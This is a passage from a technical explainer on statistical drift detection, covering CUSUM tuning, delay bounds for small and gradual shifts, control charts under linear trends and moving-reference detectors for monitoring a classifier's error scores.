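The minimum for d concerns the chance of meeting a deadline. The average delay follows a similar law, up to a point. The next table gives the average delay for CUSUM tuned to the true shift in each row, with γ = 10⁶. The values come from the exact formulas for a continuously observed signal, where no rule has a smaller worst-case average delay than CUSUM.

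| Shift size δ | Threshold h | Average delay | At one prediction a minute | Delay as a share of γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.12 | 24 | 24 minutes | 0.002% |
| 0.1 | 8.52 | 1,500 | 25 hours | 0.15% |
| 0.01 | 4.01 | 60,500 | 42 days | 6% |
| 0.001 | 0.86 | 564,000 | 1.1 years | 56% |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 937,000 | 1.8 years | 94% |

The delay grows by a factor of 62 from the first row to the second, less than the factor of 100 that 1/δ² alone would give. The increase is smaller because a CUSUM tuned to a small shift moves in small steps and takes longer to produce a false alarm, so the operator can lower the threshold and still meet the requirement on γ. When γδ² is large, the delay is approximately (2/δ²)[log(γδ²/2) − 1]. The first factor grows a hundredfold with each row, while the second shrinks slowly.

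The usual approximation, log γ / D, fails in the last two rows, where it gives 28 million observations for δ = 0.001 and 2.8 billion for δ = 0.0001, both far above γ. An optimal rule's worst-case average delay cannot exceed γ, because a clock that alarms at observation 1,000,000 without reading any scores already keeps the delay within that limit. As the shift shrinks, the average delay therefore levels off at γ.

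Ramtin and colleagues prove this by letting the shift δ shrink as γ grows. If γδ² grows without limit, the optimal delay behaves like (2/δ²) log(γδ²), a vanishing fraction of γ. If γδ² converges to a positive constant, the delay is a fixed fraction of γ, about 56% when the constant is 1. If γδ² goes to zero, the ratio of the delay to γ goes to one.

A comparison of signal and noise explains why the change comes near δ = 1/√γ. Over a million observations, a shift of 0.001 adds up to 1,000 standard deviations, and the noise in a sum of a million scores is also about 1,000 standard deviations. A shift of 0.0001 adds up to only 100, so the noise swamps it. The threshold in the last row, converted from evidence to standard deviations, is h/δ = 984, which is about how far noise alone travels in a million observations. The sum reaches it at almost the same time with or without the drift. On the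 evidence scale, meanwhile, h goes to zero. (A remark in the paper gives this limit as 1, but the formula for h in the same paper gives 0.)

An alarm after 937,000 observations is almost no evidence of a shift, since a false alarm would have come after a million on average. The average delay therefore does have a bound that holds for every possible shift, but the bound is γ itself. A larger γ does not solve the problem. The ratio of delay to γ depends only on γδ², so raising γ to 10⁸ means that the delay reaches 56% of γ at δ = 0.0001 instead of 0.001. Detection then fails at a smaller shift, but the delay at that point is a hundred times as long.

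### A detector tuned to the wrong shift

The table overstates CUSUM's performance because it assumes that the operator retunes the detector for each shift in advance. Suppose instead that the operator tunes it once, for a shift of one standard deviation. Each score then adds y − 0.5 to the sum, where y is the score's distance from the old mean in standard deviations. After a shift of δ, y averages δ, so the sum changes by an average of m = δ − 0.5 per observation, which means it tends to fall when δ is below 0.5.

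The Brownian-motion calculation that gave the two CUSUM formulas also covers this case. The sum now has a trend of m and a variance of 1 per observation, is held at zero from below and triggers the alarm at a threshold b. The average time u(x) from level x to the alarm satisfies u″/2 + mu′ = −1, with u′(0) = 0 and u(b) = 0. Solving for u(0), the time from zero, gives

E[T] = b/m − (1 − e^(−2mb))/(2m²).

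Setting m = 0.5 gives the delay formula, and setting m = −0.5 gives the false-alarm formula. With γ = 10⁶, the threshold b is 13.12. After a shift of 0.25, m = −0.25, and the formula gives (e^6.56 − 6.56 − 1)/0.125, or about 5,600 observations. At m = 0, the formula reduces to b².

| True shift δ | Average trend of the sum | Delay, tuned to δ = 1 | Delay, tuned to the true shift |
|---|---|---|---|
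| 1 | +0.50 | 24 | 24 |
| 0.75 | +0.25 | 45 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 172 | 86 |
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 5,600 | 300 |
| 0.1 | −0.40 | 113,000 | 1,500 |
| 0.01 | −0.49 | 801,000 | 60,500 |

A moderate error in tuning adds little delay. If the shift is three quarters of the expected size, the delay is only about 8% longer than necessary. But once the trend turns negative, the sum needs an unlikely run of high scores to reach the threshold, just as the memory counters needed an unlucky run of failures.

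For a shift below 0.5, the delay then grows roughly as γ^(1 − 2δ), which is γ^0.5 at δ = 0.25 and γ^0.8 at δ = 0.1. Making false alarms ten times rarer, from one in 100,000 observations to one in a million, lengthens the delay from 18,000 to 113,000 observations after a rise to 0.41. The same change adds only about 460 observations to the delay of a CUSUM tuned to that rise.

Zhou and colleagues prove a general version for any counter with a floor at zero and bounded scores. If the counter rises on average after the change, the delay grows like the logarithm of the mean time to false alarm. If it has no trend, the delay grows like the square of that logarithm, and if it falls, like a power of the mean time to false alarm. They also show that the counter rises on average only if the true new distribution is closer, in KL divergence, to the distribution the counter is tuned to than to the old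 one. For Gaussian shifts, the dividing line is halfway between the old mean and the mean the counter is tuned to, which is why the delay starts to grow differently at δ = 0.5 in the table.

Tuning the detector to a very small shift, δ = 0.1, is a fair compromise, because the delay for the jump to 0.50 rises only from 24 to about 89 observations, while the delay for the rise to 0.41 falls to 1,500. But the same problem returns with an even smaller shift. After a rise to 0.401, this detector's sum also falls on average, and the delay is about 282,000 observations, compared with 60,500 with the right tuning.

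### Detectors that adapt to an unknown shift

Lorden's generalised likelihood ratio rule does not have to be tuned to a single shift size. Neither does a mixture detector, which runs many detectors with different tunings and adds up their statistics. Such methods remove most of the penalty for tuning to the wrong size.

Ram and Ramdas build a mixture out of bets. It suits the error log well, because it requires only that the scores lie between 0 and 1, with no Gaussian assumption. A gambler bets that the mean has risen above its old value m. If the gambler stakes a fraction λ of the current wealth, a score of x multiplies that wealth by

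1 + λ(x/m − 1).

With m = 0.40 and λ = 0.4, a score of 0.55 raises the wealth by 15% and a score of 0.25 lowers it by 15%. If the true mean is m or lower, the factor multiplying the wealth averages at most one, so the gambler cannot expect to gain. Statisticians call this factor an e-value and the accumulated wealth an e-process. The detector starts a new gambler at every observation, adds up their wealth with the Shiryaev–Roberts recursion and takes a weighted average over many values of λ. It raises an alarm when the result reaches γ. The mean time to false alarm is at least γ for every old distribution with a mean of m or less.

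After a small rise from m to m + Δ, expanding the logarithm of the factor to second order shows that the logarithm of the wealth grows by an average of about λΔ/m − λ²σ²/(2m²) per observation. The best stake, λ = mΔ/σ², gives a growth of Δ²/(2σ²) = δ²/2, which is again the KL divergence. Although the detector isn't given the shift, it collects evidence at the same rate as a CUSUM designed with knowledge of both distributions.

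Not knowing the size of the shift adds little to the delay. The statistic for a stake with weight w in the average must reach γ/w, which takes an extra log(1/w) units of evidence. Suppose the operator gives equal weight to a hundred stakes, including 0.4 and 0.04, the best ones for the rises to 0.41 and 0.401. The extra evidence is log 100, or 4.6 units. With γ = 10⁶, the average delay for the rise to 0.41 is then at most roughly (13.8 + 4.6)/0.005, or 3,700 observations, compared with 113,000 for the CUSUM tuned to one standard deviation. For the rise to 0.401, the same estimate gives 370,000, a hundred times as many, because the rise is ten times smaller.

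It would not even help to know when the drift might begin. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2021), in *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test*, study a test that starts at a known observation and has to decide whether the mean is above a given value. Its chance of ever rejecting wrongly is at most α, however long it runs. This is an easier task than drift detection, which has to consider every possible onset. For scores with tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, they show that the average number of observations before the test detects a shift of δ is at most

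2(g + 2)/δ² + 1,

where g is a threshold that depends on α and on the smallest shift the test is designed for. With α = 0.001, their formula for the threshold gives about 12.4 for a smallest shift of 0.1 and 13.0 for one of 0.01. The test is therefore nearly as strict in one case as in the other. Yet the bound on the average number of observations rises from 2,900 to 299,000, almost entirely because of the division by δ².

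When the size of the shift is unknown, the number of observations needed grows slightly faster than 1/δ². Shin and colleagues cite a theorem by Farrell that the average number of observations in such a test must, for some arbitrarily small shifts, be at least about 2(1 − α) log log(1/δ) / δ². The double logarithm arises because a sum of pure noise, measured in its own standard deviations, eventually passes any fixed limit, so a test that may run forever has to keep raising its limit. This factor, log log(1/δ), grows only from 2.2 at δ = 10⁻⁴ to 3.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. But a test with a lifetime limit on false alarms has no γ at which its delay could level off, so its average delay grows without bound as the shift shrinks. Shin and colleagues conclude that if an experiment has a limited number of observations and the two hypotheses are too close together, no test with a fixed error level can distinguish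 them.

### The smallest shift in published delay bounds

Some papers on drift detection give worst-case delay bounds for changes of unknown size. These bounds can be correct, but they have to exclude small shifts, and papers often make that exclusion in the description of the model, before stating the theorem.

Ram and Ramdas's detector reaches the best possible delay for each fixed new distribution as γ grows, but their uniform guarantee, which covers all new distributions at once, requires the mean to rise by at least some fixed Δ. They show that every distribution meeting this condition has a divergence of at least 2Δ². For Δ = 0.01 and γ = 10⁶, the uniform bound is therefore about 13.8/0.0002, or 69,000 observations, to first order. This bound covers even the noisiest scores between 0 and 1, and it grows without limit as Δ goes to zero.

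Three other recent papers show less visible forms of the same assumption. Zhu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *RoS-Guard*, look for false data injected into power grids and for blocked radio channels, using many measurements at once. Part of any change is invisible in such a system because it looks like an ordinary change of state. In the visible part, they assume that every affected measurement moves by at least ρ_L. They introduce this limit as a way to filter out small disturbances caused by noise, and it then becomes the denominator of their bound on Lorden's worst-case delay:

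2hσ²/ρ_L²,

where h is the alarm threshold. With a single measurement, ρ_L/σ is the smallest shift size and the bound is 2h/δ², the familiar threshold divided by the divergence. Halving ρ_L quadruples it.

In their simulations, the delays stayed below this bound for a given threshold. The bound is less informative for a given false-alarm rate. To guarantee a mean time to false alarm of γ, Zhu and colleagues require a threshold of at least Bγ/(2σ²), where B is an upper limit on the squared length of the measurement vector. Substituting the smallest such threshold into the delay bound gives Bγ/ρ_L². If B also holds after the change, it cannot be smaller than ρ_L², so the delay bound is at least γ. The detector's delays are much shorter in the experiments, but the proof does not guarantee this.

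*Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (Moushegian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the old distribution belongs to one set and the new distribution to another, and that the two sets do not overlap. It considers models so complex that only the gradient of the log density is available, and it replaces the KL divergence with the Fisher divergence, which is half the average squared difference between the two distributions' gradients. For a Gaussian shift δ measured in standard deviations, the Fisher divergence also equals δ²/2. The detector is a CUSUM-type rule designed for the nearest pair of distributions, one from each set.

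The design needs a nearest pair of distinct distributions, one from each set, and the distance between them is the smallest shift. Non-overlapping sets don't guarantee such a pair. For example, "mean of exactly 0.40" and "mean above 0.40" do not overlap, but they have no nearest pair, because for any mean above 0.40 there is another closer to it. Moushegian and colleagues give the example of a hospital monitor that learns what stable and unstable heart rates look like. To use the method there, somebody has to decide how far apart "stable" and "unstable" are.

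*Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) describes a system whose detector has a built-in minimum shift size. The system watches groups of interacting software agents for harmful collective patterns such as collusion or hoarding. One of its signals is the Gini index of the agents' rewards, which measures how unequal they are. A CUSUM adds up how far each reading exceeds the baseline, after subtracting a fixed slack so that small fluctuations do not set it off. If the slack is 0.02 and the Gini index rises permanently by 0.01, the sum falls by 0.01 per step on average. The slack has the same effect here as k in the mistuned CUSUM. Alqithami aims for a delay that grows only logarithmically for independent deviations, but a fixed slack makes this possible only for deviations larger than the slack. In simulations with injected violations, the median delay was 71 steps, and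 half of the delays were between 39 and 177 steps. Violations weaker than those injected could take far longer to detect.

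## Gradual drift with a fixed reference

A detector with a fixed reference compares every new score with the original mean and never updates that baseline. If the mean error score drifts up from 0.40 by 0.0001 per prediction, it reaches 0.401 after ten predictions and 0.41 after a hundred, and no detector catches either shift quickly. But the shift keeps growing, so evidence of drift accumulates faster over time.

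### Evidence that starts near zero

The slope s is the rise in the mean per observation, measured in standard deviations. In the example σ is 0.10, so s is 0.001. At the nth score after the onset, the shift is sn, and that score provides s²n²/2 units of evidence on average. The first score provides half a millionth of a unit, and the first hundred together provide 0.17. By comparison, a single score after the jump to 0.50 provides 0.5. The total for the ramp doesn't reach 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, until score 436, and more than half of it comes from the last hundred scores.

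This also makes it hard to tell when the drift began. At score 436, an operator who knows the slope has, on average, only about 1.9 units of evidence to distinguish a ramp that began at score 1 from one that began at score 101. Four scores after the jump to 0.50 provide as much. If the operator misdated that jump by a hundred scores, the scores in between would provide 50 units of evidence against the wrong date.

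*Online jump and kink detection in segmented linear regression* (Munk, 2025) gives the best possible accuracy for estimates of when a change began, under Gaussian noise. The error, as a fraction of a record of n observations, shrinks like log(n)/n for a jump but only like (log(n)/n)^(1/3) for a kink, a point where the slope changes. With n = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 9 observations for the jump and 970 for the kink. The detection delay on real data can therefore be uncertain by hundreds of observations, although it is exact in a simulation, where the programmer sets the onset.

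### The growth function

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli (2021), in *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations*, extend the log γ law to drifts whose distribution keeps changing. They replace the constant divergence D with a growth function, the total evidence that the first n observations after the onset carry on average:

g(n) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ,

where Dᵢ is the KL divergence of the i-th new distribution from the old one. For an abrupt drift g(n) is simply nD. They prove that for large γ no detector can have a worst-case average delay much below

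g⁻¹(log γ),

the number of observations after which the total reaches log γ. This holds under both Lorden's criterion and Pollak's.

The proof follows the one for abrupt drift. An early alarm still requires evidence of nearly log γ, and only the time needed to collect it changes. The delay must grow more slowly than any power of γ, so that a false alarm within the same stretch of observations stays improbable. The growth function must therefore rise faster than log n. Ramps meet this condition easily, but some fading drifts do not.

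Yakir, Krieger and Pollak (1999), in *Detecting a Change in Regression*, had already proved Liang and colleagues' bound for Gaussian data whose total evidence grows roughly like a power of n. The power is 1 for a jump, 3 for a linear ramp and less than 1 for a mean that drifts back towards its old value. Liang and colleagues, who write that to their knowledge nobody had considered growth functions of this kind in change detection, add other distributions and drifts that grow exponentially, which the earlier theorem excludes. Researchers seem to have come to this problem several times without much contact. Krieger, Pollak and Yakir (2003), in *Surveillance of a simple linear regression*, modelled a gradually deteriorating machine as a change of slope. They found "virtually no literature" on detecting such a change as the data arrive, although quality engineers had studied the problem since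 the 1980s.

A modified CUSUM reaches the bound. For every possible onset within the last m observations, it sums the log-likelihood ratios for a drift that began there, and it alarms when the largest sum reaches log γ. The mean time to false alarm is then at least γ, by the same Shiryaev–Roberts argument used for abrupt drift.

Page's recursion no longer works, because the evidence in a score now depends on how long ago the drift began. Liang and colleagues show this with a mean that starts at 1 and grows by a factor of e per observation, with σ = 1. Let the scores be 1, 0 and 10. After the second score, the evidence is −3.2 for an onset at the first observation and zero for an onset at the second, so an ordinary CUSUM would discard the earlier onset. After the third score, the evidence is 33.9 for the earlier onset and 14.0 for the later one. The detector therefore has to keep the old scores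 and recalculate, and the window of m observations limits how much it stores and recalculates. To guarantee the best delay, the window must be longer than the delay.

In their simulations, too short a window barely increased the delay when the drift grew fast. The mean started at 0.1, with a standard deviation of 100, and grew by 49% per observation. After ten observations the shift was still only about 0.05σ. With γ = 10⁶, the growth function reaches log γ at about 22 observations, and raising γ to 10¹² would add less than one more. Windows of 12, 25 and 100 observations gave nearly identical delays, even though the delays were longer than 12 observations. With growth this fast, a few more observations make up for any that the window has dropped.

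### A steady ramp

For the linear ramp, the sum of the terms s²i²/2 is approximately s²n³/6. Setting this equal to log γ gives the delay

n ≈ (6 log γ / s²)^(1/3),

and multiplying by s gives the shift at the alarm, (6s log γ)^(1/3). With γ = 10⁶:

| Slope s | Rise in mean score per prediction | Delay | Shift at the alarm | Mean score at the alarm | Extra error added up by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
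| 0.01 | 0.001 | 94 | 0.94σ | 0.494 | 4.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 436 | 0.44σ | 0.444 | 9.5 |
| 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 2,020 | 0.20σ | 0.420 | 20 |

A ramp ten times slower takes 4.6 times as long to detect, whereas an abrupt shift ten times smaller takes roughly 100 times as long, since its delay grows roughly as 1/δ². The ramp's delay increases less because the shift keeps growing. It still has no upper limit other than γ as the slope goes to zero, so the detector can't guarantee detection within the operator's deadline of 50 observations here either.

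A slower ramp takes longer to detect, but the mean has shifted less by the time the alarm comes. If no slope exceeds 0.001 and every ramp continues until the alarm, the average shift at the alarm is at most about 0.44σ. The operator can therefore bound the average shift by assuming a maximum slope, even though bounding the delay would require a minimum slope. Abrupt drift is the extreme case of a fast ramp, because the full shift is present from the first new score.

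The deviation stays small even for the slowest ramps. With γ = 10⁶, the delay formula exceeds γ once the slope falls below about 10⁻⁸, and the detector is then no better than raising an alarm after a million observations regardless of the data. In that time, a ramp that slow moves the mean by at most 0.01σ.

Whether a small deviation at the alarm is good enough depends on how the harm arises. Slow ramps are safer if only the peak matters, as when a bridge fails at a certain load. But if every wrong prediction costs money, the total error matters, and the last column of the table shows that it rises as the ramp gets slower. For the slowest ramp, the mean at the alarm is only 0.420, yet the total error is more than four times that for the fastest.

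An operator who cares about a particular level can measure the delay from the crossing, the moment the mean first reaches that level. Suppose the limit is 0.45, which is 0.5σ above the baseline. With a slope of 0.01, the crossing comes at observation 50 and the alarm follows, on average, 44 observations later. With a slope of 0.001, the crossing comes at observation 500, and the alarm typically comes before it. With a slope of 0.0001, the alarm comes about 3,000 observations before the crossing. Such an early alarm is a nuisance to an operator who tolerates any mean up to 0.45. In *Multiscale detection of practically significant changes in a gradually varying time series*, Bastian and Dette (2025) therefore treat small gradual changes as irrelevant. They test whether the mean has moved away from a benchmark, the average over an earlier period, by more than a threshold of practical importance.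 The test does not address how long an alarm may take.

### Control charts under a linear trend

The formula holds for large γ and for a detector that knows the slope. Ordinary control charts meet neither condition, and quality engineers have studied their performance on ramps since the 1980s. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes subject to drifts* (Zou, Liu and Wang, 2009) compares five types of detector, including CUSUM and two generalised likelihood ratio rules, one assuming a jump and the other a ramp. The next table gives its CUSUM values, which Knoth reproduces in *Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift* to check his software. All three charts in the table have a mean time to false alarm of about 1,730, and each run length includes the observation that triggers the alarm.

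| Slope s | k = 0.25, h = 9.66 | k = 0.5, h = 5.62 | k = 0.75, h = 3.90 | Formula for large γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 412 | 470 | 564 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 355 |
| 0.01 | 57 | 62 | 69 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

On slow ramps, the charts detect drift much sooner than the supposed lower bound allows. The theorem concerns the limit of large γ, so this doesn't contradict it. At γ = 1,730, the terms the formula leaves out still matter, and it overstates the delay, as log γ / D did for small abrupt shifts. The results still follow the predicted pattern. When the slope falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the run lengths grow by a factor of 4.1 to 4.6, and the shift at the alarm falls from about 0.6σ to less than 0.32σ.

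The chart with k = 0.25, tuned to the smallest abrupt shift, is the fastest on slow ramps and the slowest on steep ones, because the sum falls on average until the shift passes k. At a low γ, noise often triggers the alarm before the shift reaches k. In the row for s = 0.001, the chart with k = 0.75 alarms on average when the shift is only 0.32σ.

When false alarms have to be rare, noise helps much less. If the CUSUM tuned to one standard deviation with γ = 10⁶ is run on the ramp with s = 0.001, its sum falls on average for the first 500 observations. The run-length formula for a mistuned CUSUM, applied at each stage of the ramp, gives about a 2% chance of an alarm within the first 300. Without noise, the sum would reach the threshold at about observation 660, and noise usually brings the alarm somewhat earlier. The same chart needs 24 observations to detect the jump to 0.50, so an operator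 could not predict the delay on the ramp from the chart's record on abrupt drift.

The main alternative is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart. It keeps a running average that gives each new score weight λ and all earlier scores together weight 1 − λ, and it alarms when the average leaves its limits. Knoth, in *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*, reproduces values that F. F. Gan published in 1991 for three such charts with a mean time to false alarm of 500. At a slope of 0.001, the chart with the longest memory (λ = 0.047) took an average of 185 observations to alarm, and the one with the shortest (λ = 0.676) took 289. At a slope of 1, the longest-memory chart was slower, taking 5.3 observations against 4.1. At a slope of 0.0001, the three averages were between 424 and 482, only 4% to 15% shorter than the mean time to false alarm. The mean of the scores had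 moved by less than 0.05σ by then, and most of the alarms would have come without any drift, so these averages hardly measure detection delay.

Aerne, Champ and Rigdon (1991), in *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend*, included the Shewhart chart in a similar comparison. This chart uses only the latest score, which makes it slow to detect a ramp. At a slope of 0.01, direct calculation with 3σ limits gives an average delay of about 90 observations, compared with 54 for the best of their EWMA charts. The Shewhart chart is slower even though it raises false alarms more often (one in 370 observations, compared with one in 465), which should favor faster detection.

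### When nobody knows the slope or the baseline

The best detector for a ramp uses its slope, which an operator rarely knows. Yakir and colleagues avoid this by using each score as the estimate of the mean for the next one. With y as the distance from the old mean in standard deviations, each step adds

yᵢ₋₁yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁²/2.

They prove that, as γ grows, this rule reaches the best possible delay on any steadily growing drift of the required form. The theorem is correct but remote from practice. After a shift of δ, the added term averages (δ² − 1)/2, so the sum falls until the shift exceeds one standard deviation. On the ramp with s = 0.001, the shift takes 1,000 observations to get that large, whereas a detector that knows the slope has a total delay of 436. The result becomes useful only when even the best detector alarms at shifts well above σ, which at this slope would require γ above 10⁷².

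Averaging several recent scores gives a less noisy estimate. Xie, Moustakides and Xie (2022), in *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection*, do this for abrupt drifts of unknown size. Their detector differs from the one in Liang and colleagues' paper, despite the name. If the estimate averages w scores, the expected gain per step becomes roughly (δ² − 1/w)/2. With w = 100, the sum starts to rise at a shift of about 0.1σ. On a ramp, the average also lags behind the current mean, so the operator cannot simply make w as large as possible.

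Liang and colleagues search over growth rates as well as onsets and use the combination that fits best. Their rule reaches g⁻¹(log γ) for every growth rate in a bounded set, and in simulations of the exponential drift it was almost as fast as the detector that knew the rate. Someone still has to decide in advance how slow a drift the detector should be able to find, because the slowest rate in the set determines how long the window must be. In their worked example, the window length is inversely proportional to that rate.

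*Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (2023) assumes even less, only that the drift follows some unknown path from a set of possible paths. For steady ramps with a slope of at least s₀, the hardest case is the ramp with slope s₀. A detector designed for that ramp is at least as fast on every steeper one, because a steeper ramp adds more to the sum at each step. Its delay at slope s₀ is therefore an upper bound for the whole set. If s₀ is zero, the set includes the case of no drift.

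Liang and colleagues also tested their method on COVID-19 data. They tracked the daily share of the population newly infected in Wayne County, Michigan, in New York City and in Hamilton County, Ohio, starting on 15 June 2021. They estimated the baseline from the preceding 20 days and assumed that a new wave would follow a bell-shaped curve of unknown height, timing and width. They set the false-alarm rate to one in 1,000 days and the window to 20 days. In all three places, the statistic stayed near zero at first, then clearly crossed the threshold around late July.

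The example shows that the method can separate a wave from noisy daily counts, but it doesn't measure a delay, because nobody knows which day the wave began. The three places also went through the same national wave, so they provide fewer than three independent tests. The theorem doesn't strictly apply either, because a wave eventually subsides and the growth function stops rising. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the method to work as predicted if the alarm comes while cases are still increasing.

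An uncertain baseline matters more for slow drifts than for fast ones. The average of 20 independent scores typically misses the true mean by 0.22σ, which is more than the total shift that has accumulated when the best detector catches the ramp with s = 0.0001. Yakir and colleagues study a process whose baseline has an unknown level and slope even before the change. Their detector stays optimal for large γ provided that the drift begins late enough. If the slope changes at the very first observation, the data look exactly like data from an unchanged process with a different slope, and no rule can distinguish the two.

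### Drifts that level off or fade

The ramp formula also assumes that the ramp continues at least until the alarm. Suppose the mean rises by 0.0001 per prediction and stops at 0.41, after 100 predictions. The ramp has then supplied only 0.17 units of evidence, and the shift stays constant at 0.1σ. A CUSUM tuned to that shift takes about 1,500 observations to detect it with γ = 10⁶, instead of the 436 given by the ramp formula. The sooner the ramp stops, the smaller the remaining shift and the longer the delay, as for an abrupt shift of the same size.

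An operator who knows the slope therefore still can't set a detection deadline without also knowing how far the drift will go. The bound on deviation is more useful, because a drift that stops early never gets far from the baseline. But its harm can still accumulate for as long as it stays undetected, so an adversary who wanted to do lasting damage would choose a drift that stops early.

A deviation that fades is harder still. Liang and colleagues simulated a mean that jumps by one standard deviation and then falls back in proportion to n^(−θ), where n counts observations from the onset. The evidence per score falls twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, like n^(−2θ). Summing it for γ = 10⁶ gives these delays:

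| Shift after n observations | Observations until the evidence reaches log γ |
|---|---|
| σ (no fading) | 28 |
| σ × n^(−0.2) | about 115 |
| σ × n^(−0.35) | about 1,600 |
| σ × n^(−0.5) | more than γ |

In the simulations, the delay grew faster than log γ, as expected from the theory. Short windows, which had not hurt detection of the growing drift, made detection significantly slower here because the strongest evidence of a fading drift comes first, and later observations cannot make up for it once it leaves the window.

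In the last row of the table, the evidence per score is 1/(2n), so the total grows only like half the logarithm of n. It reaches log γ after roughly γ² observations, long after a clock would have raised the alarm. The bound no longer applies here, but the calculation shows why Liang and colleagues exclude such drifts. With a larger initial jump of 2σ, the total grows like 2 log n and reaches log γ after roughly √γ, or 1,000, observations, compared with about seven for a permanent jump of 2σ.

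If the shift fades faster than this, the total evidence is finite. After a jump of σ that falls off like 1/n, all future scores together provide only 0.82 units of evidence on average. A detector with a strict threshold will probably never find such a drift. The operator may not mind, since the mean has almost returned to normal, unless the brief deviation has already caused harm.

### Detecting the beginning and the end separately

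A drift that levels off has a start and an end, but a detector built for abrupt drift raises one alarm for both. *A Change-dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (Browne, 2022) treats them as separate changes. Its model has a hidden state that is either stable or changing, and in the changing state the parameters of the process move at a roughly constant rate. After every observation, a particle filter estimates the state and the rate by simulating many possible histories and keeping those that fit the data best. The detector raises an alarm when the odds that the state has changed since the last alarm exceed a threshold of 19 or 99.

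Browne tested the model on Gaussian data with a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean stayed at 1 for 25 observations, fell by 0.002 per observation for 100 observations and then stayed at 0.8 for another 100. The slope was thus 0.04σ per observation and the total change 4σ. Browne compared the model with two detectors that assume abrupt changes. One knew the old and new means. The other, Bayesian online change-point detection, had to estimate the mean from the data. The delays are averages over 30 runs:

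| Detector | Threshold | Delay at the beginning | Delay at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-dynamic model | 19 | 22 | 30 |
| Change-dynamic model | 99 | 23 | 36 |
| Abrupt change, known means | 19 | 60 | never detected |
| Abrupt change, known means | 99 | 65 | never detected |
| Bayesian online change-point detection | 19 | 53 | never detected |
| Bayesian online change-point detection | 99 | 61 | never detected |

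The growth function explains much of this difference. After 22 observations, a ramp with this slope has provided 2.8 units of evidence on average, close to log 19 (2.9). The detector with known means assumed a jump of 4σ, so a score counted as evidence of a change only when it lay more than 2σ from the old mean. The ramp took 50 observations to move the mean that far, and the alarm followed 10 to 15 observations later. Both detectors that assume abrupt changes raised their single alarm near the middle of the transition and treated the change as complete, so neither could raise another when the transition ended.

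The comparison favours the change-dynamic model because Browne gave it the starting mean, the noise level and the slope to within about 10%. Browne reports that looser limits on the slope lengthened the delay. The test also has far too few observations before the onset to show whether the model's mean time to false alarm is anywhere near a million observations, the γ used for the ramps above. Each of the 30 runs had only 25, or 750 in all, and the model raised one false alarm at the lower threshold and none at the higher.

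## Detectors that compare new data with a moving reference

With γ = 10⁶, a detector that is given the slope and compares every score with the original mean detects a ramp of 0.0001σ per observation after about 2,000 observations. Many machine-learning detectors have no original mean and instead compare recent scores with slightly older ones, so their baseline moves with the data. Under slow drift, each update adds part of the drift to the baseline, and the comparison can no longer detect that part.

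### Reasons to update the baseline

In their survey of drift detection, Hinder and colleagues distinguish keeping a model accurate from warning an operator that a system is behaving abnormally. Data that no longer resemble the present do little to keep a model accurate, so a detector built for that purpose should discard them. Discarding them becomes a problem when an operator uses the same detector for warnings.

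Seasonal changes are another reason to use a moving reference. If the classifier's mean error score is 0.37 every summer and 0.43 every winter, a detector with a baseline recorded in July raises a false alarm every January. Retraining also makes a baseline obsolete, because the old classifier's error log doesn't describe the new one. Some operators never had a trusted sample because they started logging after release, when the data may already have contained faults.

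The choice between a moving and a fixed reference can depend on the data set. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which describes a drift test for large online shops, uses a moving reference on data from the Harvard Dataverse and a fixed pre-drift reference on a benchmark from the retailer Trendyol. With the fixed reference, any change in the results must come from the current data, and the test needs much less computation.

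### Two adjacent windows on a slow ramp

Suppose that every 500 observations, the operator compares the average of the latest 500 scores with the average of the 500 before them. The operator sets the alarm at a difference of 4 standard errors in either direction. The mean rises by 0.0001σ per observation, or 0.00001 on the scale of the error score.

The centres of the two windows are 500 observations apart, so their means differ by 0.05σ on average. The standard error of the difference is σ√(2/500), or 0.063σ. The ramp therefore contributes only 0.79 standard errors, and the other 3.21 must come from noise. The probability of this is about 0.00067 per comparison.

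After 50,000 observations, or five weeks at one prediction a minute, the mean has moved by 5σ, from 0.40 to 0.90, and the classifier has gone from fairly good to nearly useless. The operator has made 99 comparisons, all of which look alike, and the chance that any of them triggered an alarm is about 6%.

This is partly because the threshold is strict: without drift, the rule raises a false alarm only about once in 8 million observations. Lowering the threshold to 3.48 standard errors reduces γ to a million and raises the chance of an alarm to about 30%, which is still low for a change of five standard deviations.

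The same rule works with a frozen reference. If the operator keeps the last 500 scores from before the ramp and compares each new window with them, the expected difference is 0.025σ in the first window and grows by 0.05σ with each later window. It exceeds the limit of 0.25σ in the sixth window, after 3,000 observations.

The moving comparison discards this evidence because it considers each of the 99 differences separately, and each is too small to matter. Their sum equals the last window average minus the first, since every other average is added once and subtracted once. That sum is about 4.95σ, or 78 standard errors.

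Longer windows help, but slower drift requires longer ones. For windows of w observations and a slope of s standard deviations per observation, the ramp contributes s × w^(3/2)/√2 standard errors to the expected difference between windows. Reaching 4 standard errors takes windows of about 1,500 observations at this slope and about 6,800 at a slope ten times smaller. With windows of 500, the expected difference stays below 4 standard errors for every slope under 0.0005σ per observation, however long the ramp lasts.

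Long windows respond more slowly and may also miss rapid drifts, according to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), an evaluation of detectors that track a classifier's performance. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) reports that the vast majority of detectors leave the window size to the user, who would have to know the speed of the drift to set it well.

### ADWIN's growing window

Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed ADWIN to spare the user this guess. It keeps one window of scores between 0 and 1 and lets the data determine its length. At each new observation it works as follows:

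1. Add the new score to the window, which now holds n scores.
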